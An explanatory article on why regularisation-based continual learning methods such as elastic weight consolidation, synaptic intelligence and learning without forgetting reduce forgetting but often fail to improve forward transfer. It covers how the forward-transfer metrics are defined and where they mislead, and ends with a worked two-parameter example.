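# Why regularisation-based continual learning can fail to improve forward transfer to new data distributions

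## What are regularisation methods in continual learning, and what were they built to do?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data distributions, usually without full access to the earlier data. Regularisation methods add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the neural network departs from its earlier state, measured either in its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or in its outputs. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which a group at DeepMind published in 2016. These methods were designed to reduce forgetting, and they usually do, so it is less surprising that they often fail to improve performance on later data and sometimes worsen it.

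*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) gives an example of that problem. A vision system on a building site checks whether workers are wearing a hard hat or a safety vest, and the superintendent now wants it to spot unsuitable footwear as well. The engineers may be unable to reuse the old training images because nobody kept them, another company owns them, or there are too many to process again. Training only on pictures of footwear is easier, but it tends to ruin the system's detection of hats and vests.

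### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this kind of damage in 1989. They trained a small network on the single-digit sums involving a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the sums involving a two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer do the sums involving a one. It even got worse initially at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Networks forget far more drastically than people do, which is why this is called catastrophic forgetting (or catastrophic interference).

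Some forgetting was expected, because training on a new task moves the weights to wherever the new loss is low, and nothing holds them where the old loss was low. But the forgetting was surprisingly severe. In their review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recall that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, which turned out to be wrong. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it learns both well when trained on the two data sets mixed together. Companies therefore tend to retrain the whole model from scratch on all the data periodically, which is expensive.

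Reducing forgetting often makes a model less able to learn new things. Researchers call this trade-off between keeping what was learned (stability) and being able to learn what is new (plasticity) the stability-plasticity dilemma. Van de Ven and colleagues trace the term to Stephen Grossberg's 1982 work, and note that the usual score, average accuracy over all tasks, easily hides the trade-off. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a rigid model with the reverse scores.

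"New" means different things in different experiments, and *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) supplied the terms most researchers now use. In task-incremental learning, the model learns a series of distinct tasks and is always told which one applies. In class-incremental learning, the number of classes grows, and the model must tell them all apart, including classes that never appeared together in training. In domain-incremental learning, the task stays the same but the inputs change, as when a driving system trained in sunshine has to handle snow. Penalties on weights have had some success with new tasks and changed inputs. Van de Ven and colleagues note that they often struggle when classes are added, because the network does not train on old and new classes together.

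### How elastic weight consolidation works

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, drew on evidence from neuroscience that synapses vital to a learned skill become harder to change. They also observed that many different settings of a large network's weights perform equally well on a given task, so a good setting for task B probably exists near the one that training found for task A. If so, training on B can stay close to A's solution. The remaining problem is to decide which weights must stay close to their old values and which can change more.

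Their answer comes from Bayes' rule. Treat the weights, written θ, as unknown quantities with a probability distribution, and let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the data for the two tasks. Then

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A).$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second is the posterior after task A, meaning the distribution over weights given A's data, and it now serves as the prior for task B. The last term does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the optimisation. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) corrected a small error in that term in the original paper, but the error does not affect the result. $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ contains everything that A's data can contribute, so if it could be stored, the data would no longer be needed.

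Nobody can store it exactly for a network of realistic size, so EWC approximates it. Training on A ended at a minimum, $\theta^*_A$, where the slope of the negative log posterior is zero. The first interesting term in a Taylor expansion around that point is therefore the quadratic one:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*_A)^\top H (\theta - \theta^*_A) + \text{constant}.$$

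This is Laplace's approximation, which replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian centred on A's solution. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives is the Gaussian's precision, or inverse variance. Where precision is high, the Gaussian is narrow, and a weight can move only a little before A's loss rises.

$H$ has a row and a column for every weight, which is hopeless for a network with millions of them. EWC makes two cuts. It substitutes the Fisher information, which approximates the same curvature near a good minimum and needs only first derivatives. It then ignores every off-diagonal entry, as if the weights had nothing to do with one another, and keeps a single number $F_i$ for each weight. Putting this back into Bayes' rule and flipping the sign gives the loss that EWC minimises on task B:

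$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

$F_i$ is the importance weight of parameter $i$, and λ is the penalty strength. A strict derivation would replace λ with the number of training examples from task A, but Kirkpatrick's group tuned λ by experiment.

The "elastic" in the name refers to springs. The penalty acts like a spring of stiffness $\lambda F_i$ that pulls each weight back toward its old value. Suppose a weight's old value is 0, and the loss on B alone is a parabola of curvature 1 with its minimum at 1. The weight settles at about 0.91, close to that minimum, when $\lambda F_i = 0.1$, but at only 0.1 when $\lambda F_i = 9$.

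### Where the importance weights come from

The Fisher information $F_i$ of a weight $\theta_i$ is an average of squared derivatives, computed after training on A. Each derivative measures how much a small change in $\theta_i$ would alter the log-probability that the model gives to a label for one of A's inputs. The average is over A's inputs and over labels drawn from the model's predictions. A weight that can change without affecting the predictions has a value near zero.

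The 2016 paper did not explain in detail how to compute the Fisher information and came with no official code, so researchers computed it in different ways. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, collected these variants and compared them on Split CIFAR-10, a benchmark that divides ten classes of small photographs into five two-class tasks. Each figure below is an average over 30 runs at the best λ for that variant.

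| Labels and data behind the squared gradient | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible label, all old data (exact) | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Every possible label, 500 old examples | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One label drawn from the model's predictions | 83.77% | 817 s |
| The true label only (the "empirical Fisher") | 83.28% | 817 s |
| True labels, gradients summed over batches of 128 before squaring | 83.38% | 667 s |
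| No penalty | 69.53% | 627 s |

Squaring the gradient of a whole batch at once is the crudest of these and probably the most common, because popular software libraries do it. Still, the variants differ by less than two points, while having any penalty at all gains roughly 14. On Split MNIST, an easier benchmark that splits handwritten digits into five pairs, the batched variant needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one to perform best. A λ copied from another paper is therefore close to meaningless without the Fisher computation it was used with, and a comparison that gives EWC a poorly chosen λ tests that choice rather than the method.

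### What happens after the second task

For a third task, C, Kirkpatrick's group proposed holding the weights near the solutions of both A and B, with either two penalties or one combined penalty. Huszár carried the Bayesian derivation a step further and got something different:

$$\sum_i \frac{k_i}{2}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{B,i})^2, \qquad k_i = \lambda_B F_{B,i} + \lambda_A F_{A,i}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the stiffness of the spring on weight $i$. The Fisher terms add up, but only the latest anchor is kept. Training reached $\theta^*_B$ while a spring was pulling towards $\theta^*_A$, so $\theta^*_B$ already reflects A's influence. A second spring back to $\theta^*_A$ would count A's data twice and bias the model towards its oldest tasks. Keeping one anchor also stops storage from growing with the number of tasks.

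Huszár seems clearly right about the mathematics, but the point has mattered less in practice. *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared both forms on a sequence of ten tasks. The original form, with its several anchors, averaged 84% accuracy, against 82% for the other.

In either version, a weight's importance cannot be negative, so with fixed penalty strengths the total stiffness on any weight can only stay the same or rise as tasks accumulate. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) describes a later variant, online EWC, which multiplies the older importance by a decay factor.

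### The original results

Kirkpatrick's group first tested EWC on permuted MNIST. Each task is the ordinary digit-recognition problem with the pixels scrambled by a fixed random rule, so the tasks are equally hard but need different solutions. With plain training, the network forgot earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved the first task fairly well, but left too little of the network free to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new task and retained the old one.

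They also measured how much two tasks relied on the same weights by comparing their Fisher matrices. When the tasks' images differed only in a small patch of pixels, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. When almost the whole image differed, the tasks used different weights in the early layers but still shared weights in the layers near the output.

The second, harder test used ten Atari games, which an agent played in turn and sometimes revisited. Each game added up to 1 point to the total score, with 1 representing human-level play, so the maximum was 10. Agents without EWC never scored above 1 in total, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. The EWC agents also had other help, including a short-term store of recent experience and a few reserved parameters for each game. The total score doesn't distinguish between remembering old games and learning new ones faster,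 but in 2016 researchers were mainly interested in remembering.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original EWC paper, tested the method on permuted and rotated digits. It confirmed that EWC substantially reduces forgetting compared with plain training, but found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. The method is ten years old and still in everyday use. Liu and Chang list recent applications in image classification, object detection and instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a general model to follow requests.

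### Other penalties on weights

The simplest relative of EWC is the uniform penalty, known as L2, which sets every $F_i$ to 1. It pulls weights towards their old values, whereas ordinary L2 regularisation (weight decay) pulls them towards zero. Nguyen and colleagues write several methods as a loss on the new data plus a quadratic penalty, which is defined by a matrix and scaled by λ. The identity matrix gives L2, the diagonal Fisher gives EWC, and setting λ to zero removes the penalty.

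Synaptic intelligence (SI) fills it in during training. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, follow each weight along its path and add up how much its movements lowered the loss:

$$\omega_i = -\int \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

Summed over all the weights, these contributions equal the total drop in loss. At the end of each task, SI divides each weight's contribution by the square of the distance the weight moved, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero, and adds the result to that weight's running importance. The penalty therefore most strongly resists changes to weights that moved little but reduced the loss a lot. SI doesn't need the separate pass through the data that EWC makes at the end of a task, and it anchors the weights only to the latest solution. Noise from small training batches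 inflates the importance estimates, so the penalty strength usually has to be lower than theory suggests. Zenke and colleagues wrote that preserving the important weights will almost inevitably lower performance on the new task somewhat, but they expected this loss to be small compared with the gain on both tasks together.

Memory aware synapses (MAS) asks about outputs where SI and EWC ask about the loss or the likelihood. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, define a weight's importance as the sensitivity of the network's output to that weight, averaged over $N$ data points:

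$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

The MAS formula contains no labels, so it can be computed on whatever data the model encounters after deployment. What it protects then depends on how the model is used. The MAS paper gives the example of a surveillance camera, which sees the world from one fixed spot. The model doesn't need to handle other viewing conditions, so it can forget them and free part of the network for something else. Measuring importance from the outputs rather than the loss has another advantage. At the end of training the loss is near its minimum, so its gradients are close to zero and are a poor guide to importance. However, Liu and Chang argue that MAS misjudges some weights in a different way.

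The three methods also handle multiple tasks differently, according to an appendix to *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024). The original form of EWC keeps a separate quadratic term for each task. SI merges the terms into one, scaled by how far each weight moved. MAS adds the importances together.

### Keeping a distribution over weights

Variational continual learning (VCL) stays closer to the Bayesian idea. In place of a single value for each weight it keeps a mean and a variance. On task $t$ it looks for the distribution $q_t$ that maximises

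$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_t}\left[\log p(y_n \mid \theta, x_n)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_t \,\Vert\, q_{t-1}\right).$$

The first part measures how well the model fits the new data. The second part penalises moving away from the distribution left over from the previous task, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For Gaussians, this penalty includes the squared change in each weight's mean divided by twice the weight's old variance. This is the same quadratic form as EWC's penalty, with the inverse of the old variance setting its strength. The variances are learned during training, so no Fisher computation is needed afterwards. There is also no λ to tune.

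Nguyen and colleagues reported average accuracies of 90% for VCL, 86% for SI and 84% for EWC on ten permuted-digit tasks. Adding a small set of stored examples from each task raised VCL's accuracy to 93%.

The Split MNIST figures from Nguyen's group need more caution: 97.0% for VCL, 98.9% for SI and 63.1% for EWC. Van de Ven used the same five pairs of digits, also with a separate output layer for each pair, and got about 99% from EWC with every version of the Fisher computation, and 85% with no penalty. The networks were not identical, but that hardly accounts for a gap of 36 points. Nguyen's group did search over λ, but the best value depends heavily on the Fisher computation, so my guess is that the search was too narrow. Neither paper settles this. Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, still list 63.1%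 for EWC in a table of rival methods.

### Penalising outputs

Protecting a model's weights is an indirect way to preserve its predictions because, as Rudner and colleagues explain, quite different weights can produce the same predictions, and a small change in weights can produce a large change in predictions. A penalty on changes to the outputs lets the weights change freely as long as the predictions stay the same.

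Learning without forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem proposed for cases like their building site, starts by running the new task's images through the old network and recording its outputs for the old tasks. At the building site, this means running the hat-and-vest detector on every picture of shoes. LwF then adds output units for the new task and trains them alone for a while, with the rest of the network frozen. Finally, it trains the whole network on two losses together. One loss compares the network's outputs for the new task with the true labels, and the other compares its outputs for the old tasks with the recorded ones, using softened probabilities that give small values more influence.

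This procedure is attractive because it uses no old images, but that is also a weakness, since pictures of shoes may be a poor sample of what the hat detector needs to keep. Van de Ven and colleagues find that LwF tends to work when different tasks have similar inputs, as with natural photographs, but is not guaranteed to work otherwise.

Li and Hoiem also found, unexpectedly, that LwF did better on the new task than plain fine-tuning in most of their experiments. They attributed this to the old answers acting as a regulariser in the ordinary sense, which keeps the network from fitting the new images too closely. Their networks had trained first on a large data set and then on smaller ones, where such regularisation would help most. This is early evidence that penalising a network for departing from its old behaviour need not hurt its performance on a new task.

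### Fine-tuning, replay and parameter isolation

The baseline is fine-tuning, which trains the model on each new distribution in turn and does nothing to prevent forgetting. It corresponds to λ = 0 in the template above. A low learning rate still gives some indirect protection because the weights change little.

Replay mixes stored data from earlier tasks into the training on new data. Van de Ven and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely used approach, and small amounts of old data can be enough, because it takes less training to retain something than to learn it. Liu and Chang list its drawbacks as memory use, privacy concerns and the risk that the stored sample is unrepresentative.

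Parameter isolation reserves separate parameters for each task and freezes those already in use. Progressive networks, an early example, add new units for every task, which prevents forgetting but makes the model larger each time. PackNet reserves parameters within a network of fixed size, so it eventually runs out of free ones.

### No term for later data

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, writes the whole family in one line. Training on a new distribution B means solving

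$$\min_\theta L_B(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(\theta) \in \mathcal{C},$$

where $q$ is some quantity whose old value, or range of acceptable values, counts as preservation. For EWC it has to do with the importance of parameters, for SI with importance along the learning path, for MAS with the sensitivity of outputs, for LwF with old predictions. $L_B$ concerns the present and the constraint concerns the past. No term anywhere is evaluated on a distribution that comes after B. Take two settings of the weights that do equally well on B and satisfy the constraint equally well, one of them a far better starting point for whatever comes next. The objective is indifferent between them. (Replay has the same gap, for what it's worth: its extra term is a loss on old data.)

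The Bayesian derivation does not fill the gap because, as Huszár remarks in a footnote, it treats the tasks as exchangeable. It assumes that, given the right weights, each data set is an independent draw, so the order of the data sets carries no information. An exact version of the calculation would reach the same posterior whether the data sets drifted steadily in one direction or arrived in shuffled order.

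The original papers discuss later tasks mostly in terms of leaving capacity for them. Zenke and colleagues observe that a task often leaves many directions in weight space unconstrained, so future tasks can use them without interfering with it. Aljundi and colleagues also want to free capacity for future tasks. They mention forward transfer, the benefit that earlier learning can bring to later tasks, as the ideal, but say that the biggest challenge in practice is forgetting.

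These methods can still help with a new task as a side effect, if the old weights happen to hold features that the task needs. LwF's results on new tasks look like an example. But the usual result is a trade-off, which Wołczyk and colleagues (2021), including Razvan Pascanu, one of the inventors of EWC, describe in *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. They write that methods that limit a network's plasticity reduce forgetting "at the cost of choking the further learning process".

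## What does "forward transfer" measure?

Researchers use "forward transfer" for at least three quantities, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. A claim like "EWC has poor forward transfer" therefore means little unless the reader knows which quantity the experimenters measured.

The building site described earlier gives an example of each kind. If the hat-and-vest detector moves to a new site with different lighting, its accuracy there before any training on the new images is zero-shot forward transfer. If the engineers train it on footwear, with a penalty to preserve its ability to detect hats and vests, learning-speed forward transfer is how fast and how well it learns compared with a network that starts from scratch. If another company trains a copy to detect gloves from twenty photographs, without trying to preserve its other abilities, few-shot forward transfer is how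 well the copy learns to detect them.

### The accuracy matrix

Most of the scores are calculated from a single table of results. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) observed that most earlier experiments reported only average performance across tasks. It proposed testing the model on every task, including future ones, each time it finishes training on one. The results form a square matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. The diagonal entries give in-distribution performance, meaning accuracy on the task the model has just learned. Entries below the diagonal give accuracy on past tasks, and entries above it give accuracy on future tasks.

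Here are invented results (in %) for two learners on three tasks. Each task has two classes, so guessing scores 50.

| After training on | Fine-tuning: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | Penalised: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Task 2 | 65 | 90 | 62 | 85 | 78 | 58 |
| Task 3 | 50 | 68 | 90 | 82 | 74 | 74 |

Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal. For $T$ tasks,

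$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

Fine-tuning falls from 90 to 50 on the first task and from 90 to 68 on the second, so its backward transfer is −31. The penalised learner loses 8 points and 4 points, which gives −6. Its final average accuracy is also higher, at 76.7 against 69.3. The penalised learner does better on both of these measures but worse on accuracy just after learning each task, which averages 80.7 against 90 for fine-tuning. On the third task, it never got past 74.

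### Zero-shot forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined forward transfer as accuracy on the next task before any training on it, minus the accuracy $b_i$ of an untrained network with random weights:

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right).$$

With $b_i$ at 50, fine-tuning scores 11 and the penalised learner 9. Only the entries immediately above the diagonal count.

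Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, average the whole upper triangle instead:

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} R_{i,j}}{N(N-1)/2},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks. This gives 57.3 and 56. They dropped the subtraction of $b_i$ because a model can do worse than chance, and they wanted a score that never falls below zero so that they could combine it with six others. The price is that pure guessing now earns a positive score.

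Single entries are noisy even after the subtraction. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato published full accuracy matrices for twenty permuted-digit tasks with ten classes each. The untrained network's accuracy on these tasks ranged from 5% to 14%. After training on nineteen tasks, a network with no protection against forgetting scored 15.3% on the twentieth, where the untrained network had scored 7.4%. The gain on that task was about 8 points, but the average gain over all the tasks was 0.9 points.

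Labels are a bigger problem. If a task has new classes or its own output layer, the model can only guess the labels before training on that task, however good its features are. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten batches of ten classes. They compared fine-tuning, EWC, SI, LwF and retraining on all the data so far. Average accuracy on the tasks seen ranged from 38% to 72%, yet all five methods had a forward transfer of exactly 0.1000, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Kumar, Chatterjee and Rai (2019), in *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning*, also got 0.1 for all five of their methods, this time on permuted digits with a separate output layer for each task. They called the measure "not very useful here".

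The score is sometimes misleading. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) reports zero-shot scores of around −10 for most methods when the classes of CIFAR-10 arrive two at a time and the model must choose among all ten. An untrained network is right about one time in ten. A network trained only on cats and dogs will almost never answer "ship", so it scores about zero on ships. That difference probably accounts for most of the −10, and it is unrelated to whether the network's features would help it learn about ships. Buzzega and colleagues say that distinct classes make this kind of transfer impossible.

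Lopez-Paz and Ranzato thought zero-shot transfer might come from a description of the new task, such as a paragraph explaining how to solve it. They did not expect much zero-shot transfer in their own experiments, because the tasks were identified only by number.

Zero-shot scores make most sense when the labels stay the same and the inputs change, but how the inputs change also matters. In the experiments of Buzzega and colleagues, every method scored close to 0 on permuted digits, because a new scrambling of the pixels has nothing in common with the old ones. On rotated digits, fine-tuning scored 49, online EWC 52, SI 53, and replay with 5,120 stored examples 73. The EWC figure has a spread of nearly 9 points, so its lead over fine-tuning is weak evidence of better transfer, but replay's lead is large. However, the test favours methods that retain earlier tasks well, because its twenty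 angles are random and a new one usually lies close to one the model has already seen. If the angle increased steadily, retaining the early ones would probably help less.

### Learning-speed forward transfer

Testing more often adds rows to $R$, and each column then traces a learning curve. Wołczyk and colleagues compare the area under such a curve with the area for a network that learns the same task from scratch. Let $p_i(t)$ be the success rate on task $i$ at time $t$, let $p_i^{\text{scratch}}(t)$ be the from-scratch rate, and let each task last $\Delta$ training steps. The two areas, and the score they give, are

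$$A_i = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{(i-1)\Delta}^{i\Delta} p_i(t)\,dt, \qquad A_i^{\text{scratch}} = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_0^{\Delta} p_i^{\text{scratch}}(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{forward transfer} = \frac{A_i - A_i^{\text{scratch}}}{1 - A_i^{\text{scratch}}}.$$

Each area is the average success rate during training. If the penalised learner averages 0.53 and the from-scratch network averages 0.60, the difference is −0.07. The largest possible gain was 0.40, so forward transfer is −0.07 divided by 0.40, or −0.175.

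The score can't exceed 1, but it can fall well below −1. The same loss of 0.07 counts as −0.7 if the from-scratch network averages 0.90, so a few easy tasks can dominate an average. The formula is undefined when $A_i^{\text{scratch}} = 1$, so Wołczyk and colleagues avoided trivial tasks. They also acknowledge that the score depends on the learning algorithm's settings. A badly tuned from-scratch run inflates every other method's transfer score.

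The area also combines speed with the level finally reached. A learner that jumps to 0.53 at once and stays there gets the same score as one that starts near zero and climbs steadily to just above 1.0 (or would, if success rates went that high). Someone who only cares about the finished model will prefer a simpler comparison, which Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, use. They take the accuracy on each new task after training on it and subtract the accuracy $S_i$ of a model trained only on that task:

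$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i,i} - S_i\right).$$

Suppose separate networks reach 85 on tasks 2 and 3 of the invented example. Relative to these networks, fine-tuning scores +5 and the penalised learner scores −9, although the two methods had almost the same zero-shot scores.

Pan and colleagues compared EWC with their own method, FROMP, which penalises changes in the network's outputs on a few stored examples. The first task was the whole of CIFAR-10, followed by five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. Backward transfer was similar, at −2.3 points for EWC and −2.6 for FROMP, but forward transfer was 0.17 points for EWC and 6.1 for FROMP. EWC therefore learned new tasks only about as well as networks that had never seen the earlier ones, while FROMP forgot about as much as EWC but benefited considerably from the earlier tasks. On permuted digits, where earlier tasks are less useful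 for learning later ones, FROMP's forward transfer was −1.9.

Zero-shot and learning-speed scores can differ even more than in the invented example. One of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's baselines gave each task its own small network, which started as a copy of the previous task's network. On permuted digits, accuracy just after training rose from 18% on the first task to 56% on the seventeenth, although the tasks are equally hard. Earlier tasks clearly helped with later ones, partly because the networks were tiny and saw each example only once, so the later ones benefited simply from more training. But the zero-shot score was 0, because the test on each future task used a network that had not yet received its copy.

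The meaning of a positive learning-speed score depends on the reference model. If separate networks reached only 70 in the example above, the penalised learner would score +6 and fine-tuning +20. Earlier training would have helped both, but the penalty would still have lowered the score by 14 points. Measuring the penalty's effect therefore requires comparing the penalised learner with fine-tuning.

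Some researchers use a jointly trained model as the reference and call a method's shortfall against it "intransigence", meaning an inability to learn new tasks. *Knowing when we do not know* (2021) argues that a model with constant access to all the data is too demanding a standard for incremental learning, and restricts the reference to the tasks seen so far. This restriction seems reasonable for judging how well a method learns the current task, though it makes scores from different papers harder to compare.

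### Few-shot forward transfer

Learning-speed scores depend both on what a model brings to a new task and on how tightly the penalty holds it while it learns. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, want to measure the first without the second. After the model has trained on task $j$, they do the following:

1. Freeze its feature extractor, which is everything below the output layer.
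2. Draw $k$ training examples per class from task $j+1$.
3. Train a temporary linear classifier on the frozen features, using only those examples.
4. Record its accuracy on the test set of task $j+1$, written $\mathrm{Fwt}_j^k$.
5. Discard the classifier and resume continual training with the full data.

The overall score is the average over the $N-1$ transitions between tasks:

$$\mathrm{AvgFwt}^k = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\mathrm{Fwt}_j^k.$$

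On most of the benchmarks, $k$ ranged from 5 to 100. There is no baseline to subtract, so a score of 60% is meaningful only when compared with another method's score on the same tasks.

The temporary classifier solves the problem with labels because it learns the new ones from the examples. Kumar and colleagues had suggested the same remedy for their row of identical scores. Chen and colleagues also argue that the measure suits large pre-trained models, whose developers often don't know what other people will fine-tune them for. Those people have no reason to keep the penalty. Chen and colleagues add that one could fine-tune the whole copy in step 3, as long as those updates stay separate from the continual training.

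This measure is less useful to a team that must keep the penalty. Their model may have excellent features for footwear, but the penalty may restrict weight changes too much for the model to use them. It would then score well on this measure and badly on learning speed. Researchers disagree about whether models that forget less do better on few-shot transfer, and a later section reviews the evidence.

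(Chen and colleagues list Lopez-Paz and Ranzato among those who measure forward transfer after the model has trained on the new task. The 2017 formula in fact uses row $i-1$, which comes before that training.)

### Weak learning flatters backward transfer

A third learner freezes every weight after the first task, so all three rows of its matrix are 90, 60, 50. Its backward transfer is 0, better than either of the others, although it has learned nothing since task 1. Buzzega and colleagues make this objection in an appendix. Any method that restrains learning on the current task can show high backward transfer with low final accuracy, and strengthening the regularisation term is enough to cause this.

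Fortunately, anyone can check for this from two commonly reported numbers. It follows from the definitions that

$$\text{final average} = \text{average accuracy just after learning} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\mathrm{BWT}.$$

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report the first and last of these for twenty tasks of rotated digits, so the middle one is easy to recover:

| Method | Passes through each task's data | Final average | Backward transfer | Just after learning (calculated) |
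|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 53% | −8 | 61% |
| No protection | 5 | 43% | −40 | 81% |
| EWC | 5 | 61% | −11 | 71% |

With one pass, the unprotected network seems to forget very little, mostly because it had learned little. With five passes, EWC's backward transfer is 29 points better than the unprotected network's, but EWC also scored about 10 points lower on each task when it first learned it. The penalty was still worthwhile on this test because it raised the final average by 18 points, but the backward transfer figures overstate the benefit.

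The CIFAR-100 results from Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues show the same pattern. EWC lost an average of under 2 points of accuracy on old tasks, LwF about 3 and fine-tuning 33. Accuracy on a task just after learning it works out to roughly 61% for EWC, 56% for LwF and 66% for fine-tuning, after adjusting for their averaging method, which gives earlier tasks more weight.

One safeguard is to report how far each method falls short of joint training on all the data. *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024), a benchmark for spotting defects in images, does this because a model may forget little and still perform far worse than a jointly trained one. Buzzega and colleagues prefer final average accuracy, which they consider exhaustive enough. That measure does reveal the frozen learner's weakness, with a score of 66.7. But it ranks the penalised learner above fine-tuning, so a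 reader who cares most about the newest task could miss that the penalty lowered accuracy there by 16 points.

Forgetting scores can also overstate forgetting. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) argues that the usual average ignores the growing difficulty of the problem. A model that chose between two classes after its first task may have to choose among ten after its fifth. Its accuracy on the first two classes will then probably drop somewhat, even if it has retained everything it learned about them.

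### Signs, averages and losses

There is no standard way to turn the matrix into a forgetting score. For the fine-tuning results above, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula gives −31. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues average over every past task at every stage, which gives −29. Chen and colleagues first average within each stage, which gives −28. They call this score "forgetting", although a more negative score means more forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues reverse the sign and include the last task, which the model has had no time to forget, and this gives +20.7.

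Another version measures the drop from a task's best accuracy at any point to its final accuracy, because later training sometimes improves accuracy on an old task before reducing it. On rotated digits, Buzzega and colleagues report a backward transfer of −24.6 for online EWC and a drop of 36.4 from the best accuracy.

Accuracy is a coarse measure. In a two-class task, the probability a model gives to the right answer can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing its accuracy. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) therefore proposes six measures based on the model's output probabilities, including its confidence in the correct class and that class's rank among the predictions.

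A loss also reflects such changes, and some papers fill the matrix with losses or prediction errors instead of accuracies. Lower values are then better, so the signs of the transfer scores have the opposite meaning. If the loss on an old task rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the backward transfer formula gives +0.15, which indicates forgetting. A negative zero-shot score means the model does better than an untrained one. The area formula does not work for losses, because it assumes a perfect score is 1, whereas a perfect loss is usually 0.

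## How can protecting old parameters block new learning?

A weight penalty blocks new learning when learning a new task requires changing the parameters that matter most to an old one. A model with two parameters is enough to show this.

### A two-parameter example

Suppose training on task A ended at (0, 0), with an importance weight of 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. Task B has its optimum at (1, 1), with curvature 1 in both directions. The two losses are

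$$L_A = \tfrac12\left(10\,\theta_1^2 + 0.1\,\theta_2^2\right), \qquad L_B = \tfrac12\left[(\theta_1-1)^2 + (\theta_2-1)^2\right].$$

If training on B minimises $L_B$ plus an EWC penalty, each parameter settles at $1/(1+\lambda F_i)$.

| λ | Solution | B's loss | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fine-tuning) | (1, 1) | 0 | 5.05 |
| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.99) | 0.13 | 1.30 |
| 1 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.42 | 0.08 |
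| 10 | (0.01, 0.50) | 0.62 | 0.01 |

Training with λ = 1 reduces B's loss only from 1.0 to 0.42. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the first parameter, which has moved 9% of the way to B's optimum. A's loss is 0.08, compared with 5.05 without the penalty. This result is good for anyone who needs both tasks, but worse for anyone who needs only B. Joint training on A and B would reach the same point, because the penalty here matches A's loss exactly.

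If B's optimum moves to (0, 1) and everything else stays the same, B's loss falls to about 0.004. The penalty on changing the first parameter is as strong as before, but learning B no longer requires changing it. So the harm comes from conflict over shared, protected parameters, and even a strong penalty can do little harm when the tasks don't conflict.

In this example, both tasks have lower loss with EWC's importance weights than with a uniform penalty of the same average stiffness, 5.05. The uniform penalty would stop both parameters at 0.17, leaving a loss of 0.70 on B and 0.14 on A.

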